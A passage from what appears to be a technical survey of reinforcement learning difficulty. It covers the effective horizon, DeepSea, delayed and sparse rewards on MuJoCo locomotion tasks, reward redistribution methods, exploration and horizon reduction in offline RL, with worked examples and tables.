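The maximum is over all actions in the states that an optimal policy visits. The middle term comes from the number of samples needed to detect a difference of Δ between two averages, which is proportional to the variance divided by Δ². A rollout's return lies between 0 and V⋆, so its variance is at most about Q^k × V⋆. The last term ensures that GORP has at least an even chance of making all T choices correctly, and it grows very slowly.

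Because PPO and DQN work differently from GORP, Laidlaw and colleagues analyse two intermediate algorithms. PG-GORP estimates a policy gradient from random episodes, then moves all the probability at one step to the action with the highest estimate. FQI-GORP fits Q-functions to random episodes by least squares, as forerunners of DQN did. With random exploration, both have sample-complexity bounds with nearly the same exponent as the bound above, although PG-GORP's bound covers only 1-QVI-solvable tasks.

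However, both algorithms settle on their behaviour for one step of the episode at a time, whereas PPO and DQN change theirs at all steps at once. The case for applying H to PPO and DQN is therefore mainly empirical. Across 155 benchmark tasks, bounds based on H tracked their learning times better than earlier bounds did.

### Why rare reward raises H and late reward need not

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the bound with three tasks. In the first, one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing. In the second, rewards are dense, and each correct action earns 1 immediately until the first mistake, after which the agent earns nothing more. The third gives the same total reward as the second, but only at the end of the episode.

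With 50 steps and two actions, the correct first action in the sparse task has a value of 2^-49 under random play. A wrong action is worth 0, so the gap is also 2^-49. With V⋆ = 1, the middle term is log₂(2^49) = 49. In the dense task, the correct first action is worth about 2 (1 for itself, 1/2 for the chance that the next action is also correct, and so on). The gap is also about 2 and V⋆ is 50, so the middle term is log₂(25) ≈ 4.6.

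| Task | Bound on H, 50 steps | Bound on H, 100 steps | Actual H, 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rewarded sequence | 55 | 105 | About 49 |
| Reward for every correct action | 10.6 | 11.8 | 1 |
| The same reward, all at the end | 10.6 | 11.8 | 1 |

H is 1 in the last two tasks because one rollout per action is enough. A correct action guarantees a return of at least 1 and a wrong one guarantees 0, whatever random actions follow. Moving the reward to the end of the episode makes no difference, because GORP uses only the total return.

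The effective horizon therefore depends on how rarely random play produces a reward that distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Delay alone does not increase it, even when later actions add noise. In the lump-sum task from the opening section, each correct action adds 1 to a total reward given at the end. With 100 steps, GORP would need roughly 190 rollouts per action, which puts H between 8 and 9. H is the same in the stepwise version, which gives the reward for each action immediately.

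But the stepwise task is easier for some learners, since a single episode shows which actions were right, and H does not measure this advantage. H also cannot predict whether RUDDER will help, because without discounting, moving rewards to earlier steps leaves GORP's comparisons unchanged. A low H means that random play finds useful information often enough, but an agent that learns from one-step updates may still take a long time to trace a late reward back to its cause.

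GORP also uses its data inefficiently, because it uses each rollout to judge a single action and then discards it. On the 100-step lump-sum task it would play about 38,000 episodes, while an agent that averaged over complete random episodes would need only about 1,000.

The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway are a more realistic example. With three actions per step, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The gap bound gives H ≤ 10.2, or about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN both solved the task in under 1.5 million steps, so the gap bound is more than a hundred times too high, but it is correct in implying that random exploration can solve the task.

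### DeepSea's effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues did not calculate H for DeepSea. The figures that follow come from applying their definitions to the bsuite rules.

At the starting cell, the random policy's values favour going right only if the chance of then finding the treasure exceeds the penalty:

2^-(N−1) > 0.01/N.

This comparison, which also determined the direction of the policy gradient earlier, fails from N = 12 onwards, so DeepSea is 1-QVI-solvable only up to depth 11.

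With k steps of search, GORP compares going right k times with going left k times. The condition becomes

2^-(N−k) > 0.01k/N.

Cells further down the diagonal are closer to the treasure and their condition is easier to meet, so the starting cell determines k. The table gives the smallest k that works, about how many rollouts GORP needs with that k for an even chance of success, and the resulting exponent.

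| Depth N | Smallest k | Steps left to random play | Rollouts per sequence | k + log₂ m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 240 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 120 | 19.9 |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 60 | 49.9 |

From depth 32 on, the search must always reach to within six steps of the end. After k moves to the right, random play finds the treasure with probability 2^-(N−k), so the number of rollouts m must be close to 2^(N−k) for one of them to find it. This puts the exponent near N.

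Other choices of k hardly change this. The best is k = N − 1 with a single rollout, which gives GORP an even chance of finding the treasure while choosing its first action. From the second action on, its search covers all the remaining steps. H is therefore about N − 1, or 49 at depth 50.

Without the penalty, DeepSea would be a goal task, for which k = 1 is enough at any depth. GORP would then need about 2^(N−1) rollouts per action, and H would still be close to N. The penalty shifts effort from rollouts to search, but H is high because rollouts rarely reach the treasure.

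The gap bound does not apply directly to DeepSea because the penalties are negative rewards. Adding 0.01/N to every reward makes them all nonnegative without changing how policies compare, since every episode has N steps. At depth 50 the bound is then about 58, more than the 50 steps in an episode, so the direct calculation is more useful.

### Other measures of how hard a task is

At H = 49, GORP needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ steps on DeepSea, far above R-MAX's limit of 127,500. Besides R-MAX's bound, Laidlaw and colleagues compare H with two measures that other researchers had proposed:

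- The covering length L is the number of episodes after which random play has at least an even chance of having tried every action in every state. An agent that explores this way needs at most T × L steps.
- The effective planning window W is the number of steps a search must cover if it ignores every reward after that. Its bound is T² × A^W steps.

These definitions give very different results for tasks with 50 steps and two actions. In the first three tasks, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Figures above a million are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

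| Task | R-MAX | Covering length | Planning window | Effective horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for every correct action | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The same reward, all at the end | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 5,000 |
| One rewarded sequence | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| DeepSea | 127,500 | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |

The bounds for R-MAX and covering length are huge in the dense task because they include enough steps to visit every state, although an agent can ignore nearly all of them. They also don't depend on how the rewards are arranged. The planning window does, but it doesn't distinguish late rewards from rare ones, so only the effective horizon H separates the delayed task from the lock.

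DeepSea is the reverse case, with a large H and a small R-MAX bound. A high H therefore means that a task is hard for agents that explore at random, but not necessarily for every agent. Some tasks with a high H are hard for every agent. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a series of locks, each H steps long and with its own reward, on which no algorithm can beat GORP by more than a factor of about 2H.

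They also considered the myopic exploration gap, which Dann and colleagues proposed in 2022 for epsilon-greedy agents. It measures how much better a policy the agent could find by adding noise to its current one, and how likely the agent is to find it. But the analysis has to allow for any policy the agent might settle on along the way. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 at every step and another gives the same rewards except for one that is missing. An agent on the slightly worse route would have to change all its actions at once to improve, so the bound grows as A^T, although H and W are both 1.

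Calculating H exactly requires a complete table of the task's states, actions and rewards, which nobody has for most problems of interest. H also ignores generalisation between states.

### Tasks with randomness, and SQIRL

GORP fails when the environment is random. It learns a fixed sequence of actions, but an agent in a random environment has to react to what happens. GORP also averages many rollouts from the same state, and in a random environment the agent may never see the same state twice.

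Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replace both parts with regression, which fits a function such as a neural network to data. Their algorithm is called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). It learns a policy for each step of the episode in turn. For step i, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays m episodes. It follows the policies it has already learned for the first i − 1 steps and acts at random from then on.
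2. A network learns to predict the total reward from step i + k − 1 onwards, given the state and action at that step. This is an estimate of the random policy's Q-function.
3. SQIRL works back to step i in k − 1 rounds. In each round, a network learns to predict the reward at one step plus the highest estimated value at the next.
4. The policy for step i is to take the action with the highest resulting estimate.

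With k = 1 there are no backward rounds, and the agent acts greedily on its estimate of the random policy's values. If the two rooms from earlier had different furniture in every episode, GORP could not average over repeated visits, but a network could learn to recognise each type of room and predict its average return.

The amount of data SQIRL needs grows as A^k, even though it never lists the A^k action sequences. Each backward round takes a maximum over A actions, which in the worst case multiplies the mean squared error by A. The agent needs correspondingly more data to keep the final errors smaller than the gap between the actions' values.

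The stochastic effective horizon is the minimum over k of

k + log_A(1/Δ²),

where the task must be k-QVI-solvable and returns must lie between 0 and 1. Here Δ is the smallest gap in any state at any step, not just in the states that an optimal policy visits. The definition no longer refers to GORP, so it applies to random and deterministic tasks alike. In deterministic tasks it is an upper bound on H, apart from a logarithmic term.

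This bound can be loose. In the ordinary, deterministic DeepSea at depth 50, the smallest gap is the 0.0002 penalty that separates left from right in every cell off the diagonal. The smallest workable k is 44, so the stochastic measure is 44 + 24.6, or about 69, compared with an H of 49. The measure includes the sampling needed to learn to avoid a tiny penalty in cells from which the treasure is already out of reach.

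For a network class of complexity d and a permitted shortfall of ε, SQIRL's cost is at most of order

k × 5^k × T³ × d × A^H̄ / ε

steps, ignoring logarithms, where H̄ is the exponent k + log_A(1/Δ²) for the chosen k. The factor 5^k disappears in simpler settings, such as a table of values. Comparable guarantees for optimistic exploration require the environment to have a special structure, because the exploration bonuses have to pass through the network along with the values. SQIRL avoids this complication by collecting its data at random before it fits anything.

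The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the Q-functions involved and that training finds the best fit to the data, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues tested SQIRL with real networks on randomised versions of the 155 benchmark tasks, where it solved 69 and GORP solved 26. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a replacement for PPO or DQN, partly because k and m need tuning for every task.

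## How MuJoCo and other dense-reward benchmarks differ

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move when motors turn their joints and their feet hit the ground. It doesn't define a reward, so results "on MuJoCo" usually refer to standard locomotion tasks that run on it, in which a simulated robot learns to run, hop or walk. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, twenty times as many as in the deepest grid in bsuite, yet agents that explore with simple random noise routinely learn these tasks.

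### The HalfCheetah and Hopper rewards

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six motors. In the widely used version from OpenAI's Gym library, the reward at each step is

r = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared motor commands).

Each command lies between −1 and 1, and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. Suppose the robot moves 0.25 metres forward in one step, with all six commands at 0.5. Its speed is 5 metres per second, the effort penalty is 0.1 × 6 × 0.5² = 0.15, and the reward is 4.85. If a different set of commands had the same effort penalty but moved the robot only 0.2 metres, the reward would be 3.85. The agent can compare the two sets of commands after trying each for one step.

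A 1,000-step episode of HalfCheetah gives the agent 1,000 graded measurements of how well the robot is running. In DeepSea, individual steps give no information about where the treasure is. At depth 50, 1,000 steps make up 20 episodes, and an agent that explores at random will almost certainly get no useful signal from any of them.

Hopper, a one-legged robot with three motors, has an extra term:

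r = forward speed + 1 − 0.001 × (sum of the squared motor commands).

The constant 1 is a bonus for staying upright, and the episode ends if the robot falls. Over 1,000 steps, standing still earns about 1,000 and hopping at 2 metres per second earns about 3,000.

The bonus discourages falling only because a fall ends the episode. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which replays stored experience and favours varied actions, in a continuing version of Hopper. In this version, a fall returns the robot to its starting position and rewards continue, so the robot collects the constant bonus whether or not it falls. In most runs, the continuing agent earned a higher average reward per step than ordinary SAC, but its return per episode was below 1,000. The continuing agent did as well as ordinary SAC when the bonus was replaced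 with a penalty for falling.

The name of a task doesn't always identify its reward, either. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses the same robots but rewards them for staying close to a target speed, in episodes of only 100 steps. Its scores are not comparable with the ones below.

### Why 1,000 steps need little foresight

Running is repetitive. Each stride takes a fraction of a second and returns the robot to nearly the same posture, where it can earn the same reward again. Each command mostly affects the current stride and the next few, so an agent that handles each stride well and ends it in a position to start another will do well over the whole episode without planning all of it.

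Early evidence for this came from model-predictive control, in which a planner finds the best actions over a short window, takes the first one, and then plans again from the new state. In 2012, Tassa, Erez and Todorov used this method with the simulator as the model. Their simulated humanoid could get up from the floor and recover from hard pushes without any training. In 2018, Chua and colleagues replaced the simulator with an ensemble of neural networks that learned the dynamics from data. Their method, PETS, planned only 30 steps ahead on HalfCheetah, which is 1.5 seconds of a 50-second episode, and ignored all later rewards. It matched SAC's performance with about an eighth of the data.

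The same 30-step window would be too short in DeepSea at depth 50. The first 30 steps toward the treasure bring only penalties, so a planner limited to that window would go left even with a perfect model of the grid.

More recent planners often use even shorter windows but still account for later rewards. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) plans only three steps ahead, then adds a learned estimate of the return after that. Most of its foresight comes from that estimate. The discount factor γ still matters on these tasks. The 2025 work on continuing SAC found that ordinary SAC was more sensitive to γ than the continuing version, especially when γ was close to 1. Looking a few dozen steps ahead can be enough for running, but an agent that considers only the next step may well lunge forward and fall.

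Mania, Guy and Recht showed in 2018 how simple a successful policy can be. Their policies were linear, so each motor command was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. HalfCheetah has 17 readings and six motors, which makes 102 weights. The search method is also simple:

1. Pick a random direction in which to change the weights.
2. Play an episode with the weights moved slightly in that direction, and another with them moved the opposite way.
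3. Repeat this for several directions, then shift the weights towards the changes that gave higher returns.

This random search was competitive with the deep reinforcement learning methods of the time on the standard locomotion tasks, although its results varied a lot between random seeds. It works because a small change to the weights usually makes the robot run slightly faster or slower, so nearly every pair of episodes shows which way to adjust the weights. In DeepSea, the same search would at first learn only to go left, because moving right is penalized.

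Other popular benchmarks also tend to be much easier than the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues drew their 155 tasks from Atari games (67), the video-game-like levels of Procgen (55) and the small gridworlds of MiniGrid (33). In 104 of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is optimal. PPO solved 95 tasks within five million steps, and 80 of those had this property.

None of these tasks uses MuJoCo, and H is not directly defined for continuous actions. If each of HalfCheetah's six motors had only three settings, there would be 3⁶ = 729 possible actions per step. With one step of search and one rollout per action, GORP would then need 729 million steps for a 1,000-step episode. H may still be small in this coarse version, but nobody in the work described here has measured it.

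### The same tasks with all the reward at the end

Locomotion tasks are also good for testing delay, because an experimenter can hold back the rewards and give the total later without changing the robot, its motors or the return of any episode.

In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) first gave SAC its accumulated reward only every k steps on two locomotion tasks. Performance got steadily worse as k increased. When they gave the whole return at the last step of the episode, SAC learned no useful behaviour. The table shows the final scores, averaged over five runs, on this version of the task for SAC and for TD3, another actor-critic method that replays stored experience.

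| Method, with all reward at the end | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC with ten-step returns | 626 | −42 |
| SAC with λ-returns (λ = 0.9) | 566 | −112 |
| TD3 | 235 | −123 |
| TD3 with redistributed reward | 2,981 | 6,844 |

The first three scores in each column are worse than standing still, which would earn about 1,000 on Hopper and 0 on HalfCheetah. Gangwani and colleagues also tried 3-step and 20-step returns and values of λ from 0.5 to 1, but none of these solved the tasks.

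The last row uses a simple form of redistribution. The agent rescales each episode's return so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1, then uses the result as the reward for every step in that episode. If returns have ranged from −200 to 1,800, each step of an episode with a return of 800 gets 0.5. Bad steps in a good episode get too much credit, but similar steps also occur in other episodes, and the critic averages over them.

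This averaging can show which individual actions are better. In an example from Gangwani and colleagues, an agent chooses a₁ or a₂, then a₃ or a₄. The sequence a₁, a₄ has a return of 3, and the other three sequences have a return of 1. If all four are equally common, episodes containing a₁ have an average return of 2, compared with 1 for a₂, and the averages for a₄ and a₃ are also 2 and 1, so both comparisons favour the right action. In general, if an agent visits each state at most once per episode, the difference between two actions' averages in a state equals the difference between their Q-values under the policy that collected the data. The method therefore has a good chance of working on tasks where a poor policy's Q-values already indicate how to improve it. It can fail on other tasks, and Gangwani and colleagues warn that if the agent gets stuck in one region, the redistributed rewards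 may keep it there.

Their table does not include scores with the ordinary, immediate reward. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, who introduced TD3 in 2018, reported about 3,600 on Hopper and 9,600 on HalfCheetah after a million steps. The comparison is rough because the code and training times differ, but it suggests that redistribution recovers most but not all of the lost performance.

### Learning a reward for each step

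Uniform redistribution gives a good stride and a stumble in the same episode the same reward. An alternative is to train a network to predict a reward for each step, so that the predictions add up to the observed return. This takes a lot of computation when episodes have 1,000 steps, because each training example requires evaluating the network on every step. RUDDER instead predicts the return throughout the episode and uses the changes in that prediction as rewards.

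Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, avoid this by sampling. They pick K of an episode's T steps at random, add up the predicted rewards r̂ for those steps, and scale the sum up to the full episode. The training loss is

(R − (T/K) × sum of r̂ over the K steps)²,

where R is the true return. With T = 1,000 and K = 64, each predicted reward counts about 15.6 times.

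Sampling adds an error, because the 64 steps may not be typical of the episode. The error is larger if the predicted rewards vary a lot from step to step, so minimising the loss also discourages variation. Ren and colleagues show that the average loss equals the ordinary loss, computed on all the steps, plus

T² × (variance of r̂ within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

This penalty disappears when K = T. When K = 1, the best solution is to spread each return evenly over its episode and average over episodes, much as Gangwani and colleagues do. At K = 64, the penalty has about 1.5% of the weight it has at K = 1.

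In most of the tasks, Ren and colleagues got better results with the penalty than without it. A million steps of HalfCheetah provide only 1,000 returns from which to learn a million step rewards, so many reward functions fit the data, and some of them would be useless for training a policy. Values of K above 64 helped noticeably only on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

The experiments compared the method with uniform redistribution, RUDDER and two other approaches, using SAC as the underlying agent and 30 runs per task. The method generally learned faster and reached better final policies. Its learned rewards correlated closely with how far the robot moved forward at each step, although the agent received only the total reward at the end of each episode. On four Atari games with the same end-of-episode reward, the method came first in three, while uniform redistribution did better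 on Road Runner.

In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, Xiao and Jiao (2025) predict a range of plausible rewards for each step instead of a single value. They report better results than Ren and colleagues' method on most of their six tasks, which include Hopper and HalfCheetah. Their explanation is that rewards at neighbouring steps depend on each other, and methods that predict each reward from the current state and action ignore this dependence. The correlation between rewards at consecutive steps is 0.92 on Hopper and 0.54 on HalfCheetah.

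These correlations do not show that such methods are missing anything. A robot that is moving fast now will still be moving fast at the next step, so rewards that depend only on the current state and action will be correlated too. The two robots' correlations may differ mostly because a step lasts 0.008 seconds in Hopper and 0.05 seconds in HalfCheetah. If Hopper's correlation decays at a constant rate, it falls to about 0.59 after 0.05 seconds, close to HalfCheetah's. The improvement may be real, but these correlations do not explain it.

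### Why delay hurts these agents

Moving all the reward to the end of an episode leaves the effective horizon H unchanged, but it severely harmed the performance of SAC and TD3. The two results are compatible because H describes a search that compares complete returns, while SAC and TD3 rely on a critic.

Random search over linear policies also compares complete returns, so giving the total reward at the end of the episode makes no difference to it. On tasks such as Hopper, Mania and colleagues had to subtract the bonus for staying upright because the search otherwise tended to settle on standing still, but this subtraction requires only the total reward and the length of the episode. Their results therefore show that simple agents can learn to run from end-of-episode reward alone. Gangwani and colleagues make the same point about evolution strategies, a similar family of methods, but note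 that these methods usually need more data than agents that learn from individual steps.

Discounting is one of several difficulties for the critic. Both teams used γ = 0.99, which reduces the weight of a reward 999 steps away to about 0.00004. If a HalfCheetah agent earns 6,844 over an episode, the discounted return at the first step is about 684 if the reward arrives evenly and 0.3 if it all arrives at the end. Small errors in the critic's estimates could easily hide the effect of an early action.

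On Hopper, discounting also changes which behaviour is best for the agent. Suppose the robot earns 3 per step but receives the total only when it falls or the time runs out. The discounted value of falling after t steps is about 3t × 0.99^t, which is 110 at 100 steps and only 0.13 at 1,000. The agent therefore maximises its discounted return by falling after about 100 steps, with a score of 300. With the usual immediate reward, it would do better by staying upright. The three low Hopper scores, from 235 to 626, are not far from 300, but Gangwani and colleagues did not test whether discounting caused them.

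The critic also lacks information needed to predict the delayed reward. The standard sensor readings describe the robot's posture and speed, but not how much reward has accumulated or how many steps remain, so identical readings can be followed by very different rewards. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gangwani and colleagues also tested a robot arm inserting a peg into a hole, where the reward comes at the end and depends only on the final distance between peg and hole. SAC scored 104 on this task, barely above the random policy's 90, while SAC with redistributed reward scored 160.

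Learning from complete returns avoids the critic's errors but adds noise from up to 999 other actions. Gangwani and colleagues suspect that with end-of-episode reward, the errors of one-step learning and the variance of complete returns are both so large that no mixture of the two methods works well. Redistribution removes the long delay by giving the critic a reward at every step again. An experiment that set γ = 1 and added the elapsed time and accumulated reward to the sensor readings would help show how much of the drop in performance comes from the delay itself.

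### Sparse versions

Delayed reward still tells the agent how well it did in every episode. Sparse versions of the same tasks take this away. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) sets out both kinds side by side:

| Task | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot moves forward | Proportional to its forward displacement | 1 if it gets more than 5 units forward, otherwise 0 |
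| Humanoid stands up | Height of its centre of mass | 1 if its centre of mass is above 0.5 units, otherwise 0 |
| Robot arm pushes a block | Rises as the block nears the target | 1 if the block is within 0.05 units of the target, otherwise 0 |

If the four-legged robot moves forward 1 unit in one episode and 4 in the next, the dense reward shows an improvement, and so would the same reward given at the end of the episode. The sparse reward is 0 both times because the robot hasn't passed 5 units. Redistribution can't help until it does, so the sparse version tests exploration much as DeepSea does.

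Sparse-reward control still poses a different exploration problem from DeepSea, because motor commands have fairly consistent effects. Dabney and colleagues found that repeating random actions worked much better than ordinary epsilon-greedy on a sparse-reward task of swinging a pole upright on a cart. Several pushes in the same direction help the cart build the momentum it needs. Repeating actions gains nothing on DeepSea with randomised actions.

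Exploration methods can also hurt performance when rewards are plentiful. In Dabney and colleagues' tests on 57 Atari games, adding random network distillation to R2D2 lowered its median score from 16.4 to 11.1. The average rose slightly, from 39.6 to 42.2, because a few games improved a lot.

### One exploration method on DeepSea and Cheetah

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, published in September 2026, compares the same exploration methods on both kinds of task. Besides the reward-free DeepSea test mentioned earlier, the researchers ran the agents without rewards in a spiral maze and on Cheetah, DeepMind's version of the two-legged runner. On Cheetah, they counted the combinations of horizontal and vertical speed each agent reached.

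Their method, DEVOTE, starts from fixed random functions, like the prior networks described earlier. One network learns to cancel these functions in situations the agent has visited, and the remainder measures novelty. A second network predicts how much novelty the agent can reach later, which makes the exploration deep.

DEVOTE matched the best of the other methods on DeepSea and beat them all in the maze and on Cheetah. SAC, which explores only through the randomness of its actions, did poorly on all three. The other methods were inconsistent. Random network distillation improved on SAC on DeepSea and Cheetah but failed in the maze. An ensemble with prior networks did well in the maze but helped little elsewhere, even on DeepSea, where similar ensembles had succeeded in earlier work. This ensemble used SAC instead of DQN, which may explain the difference.

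The researchers also removed parts of DEVOTE to see which ones mattered. The type of random function was important on Cheetah but not on DeepSea, where the input is one-hot and so almost any random function gives a usable measure of novelty. On Cheetah, the function has to change at a suitable rate as the robot's posture and speed change. If it changes too slowly, the agent will treat new situations as familiar, and if it changes too quickly, tiny variations in posture will look new. The researchers chose this rate separately for each environment in preliminary tests, which may have given DEVOTE some advantage over the other methods.

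A robot can cover many speeds without running well, because it can reach unusual speeds by tumbling. Two further tasks, which do have rewards, come closer to testing both abilities. In one, a four-legged robot gets a reward for its speed towards a goal, plus a bonus of 2,500 when it comes within a metre of it, but a wall blocks the direct route. The robot learns to walk from the dense reward, but following that reward then leads it into the wall. To get around the wall, it has to accept lower or even negative rewards for a while, as an agent does on DeepSea's diagonal. In the other task, a robot arm gets a reward for lifting a cube, but nothing guides it towards where it should put the cube. DEVOTE earned the highest return on both tasks and reached the goals sooner than the other methods.

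### What the two benchmarks measure

| | DeepSea | Standard MuJoCo locomotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Small penalties, then 1 at the end of a single route | Speed minus effort at every step, sometimes with a bonus for staying upright |
| Exploration | Random actions take about 2^N episodes | Small random changes to the current behaviour are usually enough |
| Credit assignment | Over N steps, with no noise in the ordinary version | Mostly over the next few strides |
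| Actions | Two, whose directions vary from cell to cell | Continuous commands to several motors at once |
| Generalisation | One-hot input gives almost no help | Similar postures usually need similar commands |
| What a high score shows | The agent can find a rare sequence and repeat it | The agent can control a complicated body precisely |

The last row is the main reason to use MuJoCo. An agent must send HalfCheetah six commands 20 times a second, and Hopper three commands 125 times a second. The right commands depend on the robot's posture, its speed and which parts of it are touching the ground, and a slightly mistimed push can tip Hopper over. DeepSea doesn't test any of this, because the agent only chooses between two moves and the grid always responds the same way. Several of the best DeepSea agents store a separate value for each action in each cell, so they would need a different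 design to control a robot.

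## Making a long task behave like a short one

A simulated robot can run for 1,000 steps without planning far ahead because each stride resembles the last. Most long tasks don't divide into similar short pieces, but a designer can often reduce the number of decisions between an action and its reward, or start training from a policy that already succeeds occasionally.

### The arithmetic of fewer decisions

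An agent that acts at random opens a lock with 50 steps and two actions per step about once in 10¹⁵ tries. A macro-action is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent chooses as a unit. If every macro-action lasts five steps, the agent makes ten decisions instead of 50. If each decision is between two macro-actions and only one is correct, random choices open the lock about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries.

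The search is shorter only because the designer left some sequences out. An agent that could choose any of the 32 possible five-action sequences would have fewer decisions to credit, but it would still face 32¹⁰ = 2⁵⁰ combinations. However, if the right sequence is missing from even one of the ten menus, the agent can never open the lock. On DeepSea, the same fixed sequence leads to different places from different cells, so a short menu would rarely contain the right one. "Go right five times" would always work, but only an agent that already knew the route could carry it out.

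A subgoal is an intermediate result the agent can aim for. Suppose the agent gets a small reward each time it completes another five correct steps of the lock. It needs about 32 tries to find the first five actions and about 32 more for each further five, or roughly 320 in total. Subgoals help only if they are right, because the agent will pursue a misleading reward just as readily.

The n-step targets described earlier help only with credit assignment, so the agent still has to find the reward.

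A good starting policy shortens the search without changing the task. If it picks the right action with probability 0.9 at each step, it gets all 50 steps right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 194 tries.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Expected tries, 50 steps | Expected tries, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (random play) | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 80% | 70,000 | 5 billion |
| 90% | 194 | 38,000 |
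| 99% | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The number of tries still grows exponentially with the length of the task, because doubling the length squares it. But at any given length, the agent needs far fewer tries. If GORP's rollouts on the 50-step lock followed the 90% policy instead of playing at random, its exponent would fall from about 49 to about 9. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a version of H defined in this way helps predict how much a pre-trained policy speeds up learning. The remedies also combine. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each of ten macro-decisions succeeds about once in three tries.

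These figures assume that accuracy per step does not depend on the length of the task, which is too optimistic for language models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested a model on chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. One task had 24 steps and another had 48, and the first 24 steps were the same in both. The model got all 24 of these steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. If errors were equally likely at every step, accuracy per step fell from about 99.4% to 98.6%, so the error rate more than doubled.

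### A billion recorded steps

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour. If the record covers everything the agent needs, the agent doesn't have to explore, so any remaining difficulty comes from the rest of learning. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used this setting to test whether more data can overcome a long horizon. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. In one task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing one button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal.

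Park and colleagues tried four standard methods, one that imitates the recorded actions and three that learn values. All four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and on the other three tasks their success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew.

The data probably did not cause the problem. The appendix to *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* shows that, on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data from the same scripts. It also lists nine attempted fixes that kept the horizon unchanged, including longer training and networks 35 times the default size. Several of them helped in the maze, but none was as effective overall as shortening the horizon.

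A simpler experiment suggests a cause. Park and colleagues built a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states, in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start and every step before the goal gives a reward of −1. The dataset covered all states evenly. They compared DQN with one-step and 64-step targets. As the lock got longer, the success rate fell faster with one-step targets. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

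Each target contains an estimate, and any error in it passes to the value of an earlier state. If every update added an error of 0.01, the first value in the longest lock would be wrong by about 41 after 4,096 one-step updates, but by 0.64 after 64 updates of 64 steps each. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so the two actions there differ in value by just 1, which leaves little room for error.

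### What SHARSA changes

Park and colleagues distinguish this problem with values from a second one with the policy. Even with perfect values, a network still has to learn which motor command to give for every combination of current state and distant goal. When there are eight cubes to rearrange, the right first movement depends on the whole arrangement, but if the agent is told to pick up a particular cube first, the right movement depends mainly on where that cube is.

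Their method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons:

1. A high-level policy learns from the data which states tend to come n steps later on the way to a given goal. These states serve as subgoals.
2. A low-level policy learns to imitate the recorded actions that led from each state to the one n steps later.
3. A value function learns how good each subgoal is for reaching the final goal, using n-step targets.
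4. When the agent acts, it samples several subgoals from the high-level policy, picks the one with the highest value and lets the low-level policy choose the action.

The sampling in the last step keeps the agent close to what it has seen. It also avoids adjusting subgoals by gradient, which makes little sense when part of the state is a button that can only be on or off.

The value function estimates the return from continuing the behaviour in the data, not from behaving optimally. Two alternatives that favour better-than-average outcomes performed no better. Park and colleagues connect this to earlier findings, including Laidlaw and colleagues' result that acting greedily on a poor policy's values is often enough.

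N-step targets alone improved results on many tasks, and a hierarchy of policies alone improved them on a different set. Only SHARSA and a variant that also selects among low-level actions made real progress on all four. Neither mastered them all, even with a billion steps, and more data did not always help. Errors still accumulate with only two levels, though more slowly. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. If the recorded robot took 50 steps to do what it could have done in 20, an n-step target counts all 50.

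### What short segments leave out

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue that shortening the horizon can destroy information that no amount of data restores. They give three small counterexamples for learners that see only segments of a fixed length H, shorter than the episode.

In the first example, the agent chooses left or right at the start and then walks down a corridor. Going left earns a reward of 1 at the end, and going right earns 0. The learner's segments start after the choice, stop before the reward and do not record which way the agent went. Every segment looks the same, so the learner cannot tell that left is better, even from infinitely many of them. The third example has two separate corridors, but the learner's state representation makes them look alike.

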